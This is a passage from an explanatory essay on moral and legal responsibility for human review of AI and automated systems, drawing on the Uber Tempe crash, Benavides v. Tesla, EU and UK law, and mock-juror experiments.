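The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

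Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone before setting off. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She was looking down at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. One of those looks lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

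The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The four-second estimate is measured from when the software first detected her. The two-second estimate is measured from when the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a bend tend not to look beyond their own lane. Hard braking from 44 mph would have stopped the car in about two seconds, leaving about two seconds to react.

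Vasquez therefore had control in the ordinary sense, with a clear view, working brakes and probably enough time. She also had the relevant knowledge. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, covering the software's limits, jaywalking pedestrians and a ban on using phones. She told investigators that she routinely came across jaywalkers during tests. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired, and the police officer who examined her saw no reason to test her for drugs or alcohol.

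### What Uber had decided

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one person. It said that using one operator per car let it run more cars. Vasquez had begun training for the second seat and switched to working alone that October. The operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to spot a hazard or remind her of her duties.

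It is uncertain whether a second person would have saved Herzberg. Adding a crew member did not reduce errors in Skitka's follow-up experiment. But a colleague in the passenger seat would very probably have noticed the driver watching a television show.

Uber could also have noticed. The camera that later gave the NTSB its evidence was there on every trip, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber said managers made random spot checks, but it could not document how often, and it admitted the checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had never reprimanded her, and it had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

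The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. To avoid sudden braking after false alarms, its engineers programmed the software to delay emergency braking by one second. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash by then, the software would not brake hard even to soften the impact.

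Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's own system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved the technical conflict between their systems and ran the two together.

If none of Uber's managers had seen Vasquez's recordings, they did not know that she was watching her phone. But they knew from 18 earlier cases that operators used phones, and they could have found out who else did. They had also removed the colleague who might have told them. Their ignorance was culpable in much the same way as hers, because both failed to look when looking was their job. Uber's test division had no safety department at the time, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. That may explain why nobody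 looked, but Uber chose to put him in that position.

### Causes and punishments

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

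The NTSB does not assign fault, and its reports are meant to prevent future accidents, so this is not a ranking of blame with Vasquez at the top. It sent its six recommendations to federal and state authorities, an association of motor vehicle administrators, and Uber. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised both the operator's phone use and Uber's failure to monitor its cameras.

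The criminal case was narrower. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to bring criminal charges against Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Her lawyer had asked for six months without supervision. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests, and the company closed its Tempe operation within months. The decision not to charge Uber did not show that it was blameless, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the legal process for relying on a narrow notion of control.

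Vasquez's lawyers said she was reading a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee, not watching the show, which was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, Uber's communications were part of the distraction and its share of the blame should be larger. But she had earlier told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse, that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the tablet. The tablet's records showed no such use. The inconsistency makes the later account harder to believe, and it was never tested at trial because she pleaded guilty.

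### Crumple zone or simple duty?

At the sentencing, the defence lawyer came close to describing a moral crumple zone, saying that with only one employee in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road, describing her as someone who failed at a simple duty.

Anyone who sees Vasquez as a crumple zone has to explain why she was on her phone. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their job with misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez had a clear view of the road and was not looking at it. The best available explanation is that monitoring a reliable machine is so dull that some people will find something else to do. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and the 18 earlier violations suggest that the problem went beyond one bad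 employee.

But predictable behaviour can still be blameworthy. A shopkeeper can predict that some customers will steal, and the thieves are still at fault. Predictability mainly adds to the blame on the employer, who could have planned for the lapse. It reduces the operator's blame only to the extent that the job made her lapse hard to resist, which is much more plausible if her mind wandered than if she was watching a television show.

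The crash is hard to see as a simple failure of duty, because Uber needed so many changes afterward to make the duty achievable. It put a second person back in the car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. Even with a conscientious operator, Herzberg might have died. Uber required operators to record events on the tablet, and one who looked at it for two seconds just as the car left the bend could not have stopped in time. That operator would have broken no rule, and Uber's decisions about staffing and braking would have been just as open to criticism.

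Luck also affects how simple the duty to check looks. The 18 operators Uber caught had broken the same rule, and at worst they lost their jobs. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times before the crash, and if she watched television on any of those trips, nothing happened to show her that it was dangerous. An organisation that punishes reviewers only after someone gets hurt lets them learn from uneventful days that checking is optional.

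Both readings are partly right. Vasquez met the control and knowledge conditions, so it was fair to blame her, and calling her only a moral crumple zone understates her responsibility. Uber's managers met the same conditions through their earlier choices, and they had more ways to prevent the death than she did. It was unfair that she alone faced criminal charges.

Most reviewers who approve AI output unread have a better excuse than Vasquez. She had a working brake pedal and broke a clear rule that served an obvious purpose. A claims doctor who signs denials in bulk may be following the company's normal procedure and may not have the records that would reveal a mistake. The doctor can still be at fault for signing, since the signature implies a medical judgement that nobody made. But most of the blame belongs to the people who designed the procedure and kept the records off the screen.

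## Whom does the law hold responsible?

The law can hold the reviewer, the employer and the system's maker responsible for the same missed mistake, though one of the companies usually pays. Legal responsibility also spreads more easily than moral blame. A court can make a company pay for harm caused by a careless employee even if nobody else there did anything wrong, and it can divide a loss among several parties by percentage.

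Victims can sue the reviewer for negligence, the employer for its staff's negligence or its own, and the AI system's maker for a defective product. Regulators can enforce other duties before anyone is harmed.

### One emergency call

Suppose an English ambulance service uses AI software to rate emergency calls by urgency, and a dispatcher must approve each rating. A man calls with chest pain. The software rates the call non-urgent, the dispatcher approves the rating without reading the transcript, and the man dies of a heart attack while he waits. The dispatcher had about ten seconds for each call because managers had cut the night shift.

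His family could sue the dispatcher for negligence. They would have to prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she took less care than a reasonable dispatcher would have, and that this caused his death. The duty is probably the easiest of these to prove. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the Court of Appeal held an ambulance service liable to a woman with asthma who stopped breathing after the ambulance it had promised took about 40 minutes to arrive.

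Inexperience would not be much of a defence for the dispatcher. English courts generally expect people to meet the standard of the job they are doing, as the Court of Appeal held for junior doctors in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986). A new and badly trained reviewer may therefore be legally negligent even when it would be harsh to blame her morally.

Causation is harder to prove. If a careful dispatcher would have accepted the same rating, or if the man would have died anyway, her failure to read the transcript did not cause his death. A reviewer can approve thousands of outputs without reading them and owe no damages until one causes harm that a proper check would have prevented.

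The family would be more likely to sue the ambulance service, which has more money. Under the rule of vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was not careless. The rule usually does not cover independent contractors, so a company that hires freelance reviewers may not be liable under it.

The service may also have been negligent itself, by giving one dispatcher more calls than she could read. This claim does not require proof that she was careless. If ten seconds was too short for anyone to check a rating, it is the better claim, because it concerns the decision that made her review a formality.

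In theory, the service could then try to recover its money from the dispatcher. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed such a claim against a lorry driver who had reversed into his father, a fellow employee. Insurers later agreed not to bring these claims except for collusion or wilful misconduct, so employees rarely face them, and the dispatcher is more likely to lose her job than to be sued.

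A third claim would be against the software's maker. Product liability depends on whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm, so the family might not have to prove that the maker was careless. The software might be defective because it underrates chest pain, or because it hides the transcript behind three clicks. The maker would reply that the dispatcher was there to catch mistakes.

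Finally, a regulator might fine the maker for selling a system that people cannot properly supervise, or the service for leaving supervision to someone without the means to do it. The family would receive none of the fine, but proof of a breach could help their own case. Prosecutors can also bring charges, and may charge only the individual, as they did after the Uber crash.

### Benavides v. Tesla

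A Florida lawsuit tested the manufacturer's defense that a human was supposed to be watching. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. McGee had pressed the accelerator to go 62 mph, above the 45 mph that Autopilot allowed on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it.

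According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but did not sound an alarm or brake for any of them. McGee drove through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was seriously injured.

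McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later accepted that it was his job to react to stop signs, and that he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away. But he said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

Tesla had plenty of evidence that McGee was a poor monitor. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had shut him out 23 times for inattention. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash, it had already shut him out once and given him five audible warnings. Tesla recorded all of this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of the system. It also let drivers use Autopilot on country roads, although the owner's manual said that its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads.

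McGee settled separately with the victims' side. In the case against Tesla, Judge Beth Bloom threw out claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before trial (Fortune, 2025). She let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings.

Florida has two tests for a defective design. A design fails the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. It fails the second if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Tesla argued that neither test mattered because McGee was the only cause of the crash. Bloom rejected this because Florida law allows an injury to have several causes as long as each was substantial. McGee's admission that he was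 responsible for driving safely did not make him solely responsible for the collision.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at about $129 million: $59 million for Benavides's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed only its share of that, about $42.6 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, far more than McGee's share of the losses, although the jury had found Tesla less responsible.

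Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending when last updated in July.

### Was Autopilot to blame?

Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to overturn the verdict that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". McGee was speeding in the dark, looking for his phone, with his foot on the accelerator. Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances, and that its warnings were clear. It also objected that the jury had heard prejudicial evidence about Elon Musk's forecasts, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the car's data.

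Tesla argues more broadly that any safety feature, even a seat belt, may encourage a few people to take risks. If makers have to pay when those people cause harm, they may stop adding such features, and other drivers will be less safe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups support this argument in their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), and add that some of the missing features could have created new dangers. For instance, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for things that are not there and be hit from behind.

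The victims' side replied that a maker must guard against carelessness it can foresee. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for and get better at detecting inattentive drivers. General Motors already kept its rival system, Super Cruise, off unsuitable roads. The federal road-safety regulator later concluded that Autopilot's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention". One of the victims' experts said Tesla could have prevented the crash by disabling the steering feature for a week after three forced shutdowns.

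Tesla's point about other cars is a much stronger reply to the claim that the car should have braked by itself than to the proposed week-long ban. The ban would have needed no new sensor. Tesla was already counting the shutdowns, and it let a driver cancel one by parking briefly.

It is less certain that a ban would have saved Benavides, and this is the weakest step in the case against Tesla. Without Autopilot, McGee might still have dropped his phone and looked down, as the victims' experts conceded. Other drivers had run the same stop sign without any automation. But McGee would have had no "copilot" to trust, so he might have left the phone on the floor. The jury could reasonably have found that a ban would more likely than not have saved her.

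Tesla's case against the punitive damages looks stronger than its case on liability. It cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over an Autopilot crash, on a record Tesla calls materially identical. It also argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant owes, which would be about $128 million here. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia made the same fallback argument in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Even if Tesla eliminated the punitive damages, it would still owe $42.6 million in compensation unless it also overturned or reduced that award.

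The verdict may help bystanders more than inattentive drivers. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing. People harmed by nominal review at work, such as patients, are usually bystanders like Benavides, because they had no part in the checking.

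The 23 shutdowns matter beyond cars because many review systems record how long a reviewer had each item open and how often she changed it. An organisation that keeps such records but does not act on them will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen nominal review. It would be bad if companies responded by keeping fewer records. The AI Act limits that option for high-risk systems. These systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, but the logs need not include how long a reviewer spent on each item.

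### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its duties on companies rather than on individual reviewers. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in some regulated products and AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and classifying emergency calls.

Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewers must be able to:

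- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of their own automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The second item is unusual because few laws name a psychological bias. But it requires only that reviewers be able to stay aware of the bias, and awareness may not be enough. Skitka told the students in her study that their aid could be wrong, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

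Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Of the five things a reviewer needs in order to check, Articles 14 and 26 together cover three: information, skill and the authority to override. Neither article mentions time, though "support" could reasonably include it, and a regulator could argue that nobody can oversee a system effectively in 1.2 seconds. Neither deals directly with the reviewer's reasons for checking, so a deployer could train its reviewers well and then pay them by the number of files they close.

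The Act's rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is stricter and much more specific than the general duty. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. However, both people can still click "confirm" without checking the match.

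These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act and postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once they apply, a provider or deployer that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. An employee who reviews outputs is not a deployer and cannot receive such a fine, but a doctor who runs her own practice could be a deployer.

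### When does a human decision count as human?

Under European data protection law, which already applies, the issue with nominal review is whether a person made the decision at all. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

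A decision that is not solely automated falls outside Article 22, so companies have a reason to put a person at the end of the process. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Under this reading, a decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it.

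The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to banks. A woman who could not get a loan asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, called the details a trade secret, and said that the banks made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would have no real protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had not decided anything and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The Court closed this accountability gap by making SCHUFA, which had the information, responsible.

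Under *SCHUFA*, a score can still fall under Article 22 when a bank clerk makes the final decision. The judgment sets no exact limit on how much the bank can rely on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant with a low score. A bank that rejected 70% of low scorers after reading their files would be harder to judge.

The UK has put a similar idea into legislation. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act does not set a minimum review time or list the documents a reviewer must read, but ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

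The same Act also relaxed the old restrictions. Organisations in the UK can now make most significant decisions by computer alone if they tell people about them and let people comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The main exception is decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. The change may make companies less tempted to employ a reviewer for show, since they can admit that a decision was automated and provide these safeguards. But a company that claims its nominal review is meaningful can still avoid the safeguards until somebody challenges the claim.

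Article 22 is also hard to enforce. A person who receives a letter with a doctor's signature cannot easily find out that the doctor spent one second on it. Regulators can demand the records and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, but they first have to know which organisations to investigate.

### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. They have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

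The directive requires courts to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. According to its preamble, this includes some kinds of misuse, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. A maker whose system is safe only if a reviewer watches it perfectly for eight hours would therefore struggle to argue that a lapse was unforeseeable.

Under another rule, if a defect and a third party's conduct together cause the damage, the maker still owes the victim the full amount. The maker can then try to recover part of that amount from the third party under national law. Only the victim's own fault, or that of someone the victim is responsible for, can reduce the payment. In the ambulance example, the dispatcher is a third party, so her failure to read the transcript would not reduce a similar claim in an EU country.

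If the directive had applied to *Benavides* and the court had found the same defect and losses, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million, instead of $42.6 million under Florida law, and could then have sought part of it from McGee. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, so the total would still have been far below $243 million. They also tend to award much less for pain and suffering.

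Victims often cannot prove what went wrong inside a complicated system, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. A court must also presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Article 14 of the AI Act will probably count as such a rule once it applies. Makers keep some defences, including one for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can limit this defence.

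The Product Liability Directive does little about an employer that gives its reviewers too little time, because the employer did not make the product. Victims have to sue the employer under national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove that a deployer's failure caused the harm, but withdrew it in 2025. The Product Liability Directive also does not cover someone who loses a job or a loan because of a bad AI decision, since it does not compensate purely financial losses.

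### Rules that settle responsibility in advance

Dividing the responsibility in *Benavides* took more than six years, and an appeals court may still change the result. Legislators can instead decide beforehand who answers for what, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does for self-driving cars. While an approved self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge" and is not criminally liable for how the car drives. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for keeping the car safe and legal.

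The user loses this immunity if the car prompts them to take over and they have not done so by the end of a set period. The user also remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must stay fit to drive. For civil claims, a 2018 Act requires the insurer to pay the victim first, and the insurer can then claim against whoever was at fault. The government plans to have the full 2024 scheme running in the second half of 2027.

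McGee would not have qualified, because under the 2024 Act a car drives itself only if nobody inside has to monitor it or its surroundings in order to step in immediately. Autopilot required constant monitoring, so British law would treat McGee as an ordinary driver. The name "Autopilot" might also have caused legal trouble, because the Act prohibits marketing that could mislead people about whether a car can drive itself and makes it an offence.

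This division is sensible, but it protects people by relieving them of the duty to monitor. The Act does not protect people in the more difficult case, where a claims doctor, a dispatcher or a driver using Autopilot still has that duty.

California took a narrower approach with AB 316, which came into force in January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That defense is close to the responsibility gap Matthias described, in which nobody is responsible because the machine acted by itself.

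But the law still lets defendants argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else, possibly the reviewer, was partly at fault. Tesla never needed the argument that AB 316 forbids, because it blamed McGee. So the law may prevent cases where nobody is held responsible, but not cases where the wrong person is.

AB 316 also does not specify how to divide responsibility between a maker and a deployer. The UK's rule for cars assigns responsibility clearly but covers only one technology. The UK's test of meaningful human involvement works for many kinds of decision, but courts and regulators have to judge each arrangement, and the test determines which safeguards apply rather than who has to pay.

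### Who pays for nominal review?

When nominal review causes a serious injury, these rules mostly put the financial cost on companies, and the employee who approved the bad output is unlikely to pay much of the compensation herself. Vicarious liability makes her employer liable for the harm she caused. The revised EU directive lets the victim recover full compensation from the maker of a defective product. Fines under the AI Act apply to providers and deployers.

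Victims mostly bear the cost of smaller harms themselves. Few people will hire a lawyer over a $350 blood test. Suing as a group, as Cigna's patients are doing, can help, but it is slow. Regulators can handle such cases better because they can act on a pattern of decisions without waiting for each victim to complain.

Companies cannot easily shield their staff from personal penalties, such as a criminal record or the loss of a professional licence. A duty to have a reviewer can increase her risk of such penalties by making her formally responsible for catching mistakes, especially if the law does not also require that she get the time and information she needs. It can also help the maker's defence, since the maker can point to a safeguard that was supposed to work.

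In American prescription drug cases, a manufacturer can usually fulfil its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A company that sells diagnostic AI could argue that the doctor who reviews its output plays the same role. This argument is reasonable if the doctor can judge the warning and examine the evidence, but much less so if the hospital gives her thirty seconds for each scan.

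Having a reviewer can also help a product avoid regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration does not treat as medical devices some programs that advise doctors if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. The AI Act exempts some uses on its high-risk list if the system only does preparatory work for a human assessment, unless it profiles people. Both exemptions assume that a person will judge the case, and if no one does, the public is protected by neither the regulation nor the review.

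This is not a reason for laws to stop requiring reviewers, because without one the ambulance caller would have had no chance of a correction before the ambulance service acted on the rating. But the wording of the duty matters. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make the decision when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

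A doctor told to sign fifty denials in ten seconds could point to that list and refuse. If she signed anyway, the list would make her failure easier to prove, but it would also count against the managers who set a pace that made compliance impossible.

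## Whom do jurors blame, and how does expected blame change decisions?

In experiments, mock jurors judge people who work with AI harshly, and they are harshest on those who reject AI advice that turns out to be right. Few malpractice claims reach a jury because most settle first, but doctors, hospitals and insurers still have to guess what a jury would do. A reviewer who expects jurors to judge this way has a reason to agree with the system, whether or not she has checked its output. Evidence from American bail courts suggests that judges respond to a similar pressure, though nobody has directly measured their fear of blame.

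### A missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, a team led from Brown University, asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. About half read about a missed brain bleed and the others about a missed lung cancer. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care owed to the patient. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system that had examined the same scan. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report on a radiology news site, gives the share who sided against the radiologist:

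| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it calls normal are not | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and half of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. Compared with the version without AI, the share of participants siding with the patient rose by almost 17 points when the AI had found the brain bleed. It fell by about six points when the AI had missed the bleed too, a drop small enough to be chance. So the radiologist's defense was clearly weaker when the AI had found the bleed, but the AI's failure gave little or no protection unless participants also learned how rarely it failed.

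Bernstein suggests that people often assume "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. That would explain why the error rates mattered. But even jurors who don't assume this could be harsher on a radiologist who overrules a correct warning, because the AI's success shows that the bleed could be found and the warning gave the radiologist a specific reason to look again.

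The leniency in the last row is harder to defend. If half of the scans that the AI flags are normal, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a good reason to look again. Participants may have heard "wrong half the time" and concluded that the radiologist could reasonably ignore the AI. The same information made much less difference in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes as differing in severity.

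Jurors also see a biased sample of disagreements between human reviewers and AI. A radiologist who rightly dismisses twenty false alarms spares twenty patients unnecessary treatment or worry, but none of them will sue her. The case that ends up in court is the twenty-first, in which she dismissed a correct alarm.

### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether a radiologist could disagree with the AI at less legal risk. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026) describes an experiment with 282 people. In the experiment's scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient therefore receives t-PA, a stroke drug that makes bleeding worse, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

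In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the AI's result, and reached the same conclusion both times. Participants found a breach of duty in 106 of 142 cases (about 75%) after one reading, but in only 74 of 140 (53%) after two. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when there was no AI.

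The extra reading didn't help the patient, so participants were evidently judging how the radiologist made the decision as well as its outcome. Their instructions encouraged this. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), they were told beforehand that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. But the experiment can't show whether participants valued the extra reading itself or that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. It also doesn't show which reading order catches more bleeds.

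If jurors hear only that there were two readings, a hospital could gain the same protection from a first reading that lasts a few seconds. The reviewer would then have another step to rush through, and the record would make the review look careful.

Baird thinks the results show bad incentives. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Radiologists can avoid this by accepting AI alarms they doubt. Patients then face anxious waits and more tests, and healthcare costs rise for everyone.

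### When the doctor follows bad advice

The radiologist experiments don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who follows an AI's advice and harms a patient. Legal scholars had expected doctors to face more liability if they followed an AI that recommended something unusual, because malpractice law tends to favour standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this idea on 2,000 American adults and found little evidence for it.

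Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts give great weight to independent medical experts, while American courts leave the decision to lay jurors.

Participants read about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and her doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. The treatment harms her in all four versions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings were:

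| Participants | Standard advice, accepted | Standard advice, rejected | Nonstandard advice, accepted | Nonstandard advice, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | about 6.1 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was nonstandard, they rated accepting and rejecting it similarly. Tacconelli and colleagues call these ratings statistically equivalent, but their test could rule out only differences larger than half a standard deviation. The differences for standard advice were slightly smaller than that, so a modest difference for nonstandard advice could still exist.

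The comparison does not isolate the effect of the AI's support, because a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives a nonstandard dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose shows this effect more clearly. Americans rated the standard dose 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the AI had advised against it. They rated the nonstandard dose 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 without it. For each dose, ratings were 0.42 points higher when the doctor agreed with the AI, although the patient received the same treatment and suffered the same kind of harm.

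The AI's support raised German physicians' ratings most for the nonstandard dose, by about three quarters of a point. The German public gave almost no credit for the AI's support of that dose. An expert witness may therefore be more impressed than a lay juror by a doctor's agreement with an AI, at least when the treatment is unusual.

Participants rated decisions in a single story about cancer and did not reach verdicts. Every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole thought a careful doctor could have made even the least popular decision. The physicians came from four academic hospitals and may be more comfortable with AI than the experts a court would appoint. Still, the results are in the same direction as those of the radiology experiments.

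### Blame shared with a machine

The medical experiments asked only about the doctor, so participants could not blame the hospital or the AI's maker. Experiments on cars let people judge the human and the machine separately.

Awad, Levine and colleagues ran an early set of studies in 2017, published as *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018). Participants read about a car that hit and killed a pedestrian, then rated how much each driver was to blame and had caused the death. When a human or a machine was driving alone and failed to swerve, each scored about 76 out of 100. When the machine was driving and a human was supposed to correct its mistakes, but neither swerved, the human's score fell only to 70, while the machine's fell to 60.

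Participants were not generally reluctant to blame machines. In another version, the main driver was on a safe course until the supervising driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the supervisor and blamed a machine about as much as a human. They rated humans and machines as equally competent, so perceived competence did not explain why they blamed machines less when both drivers failed. That difference also disappeared when the car had to choose between killing one person and killing five.

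Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would be too lenient with carmakers when the driver and the car both failed. The *Benavides* verdict partly supports this prediction. The jury found the driver twice as responsible as Tesla, but it also punished Tesla with heavy damages.

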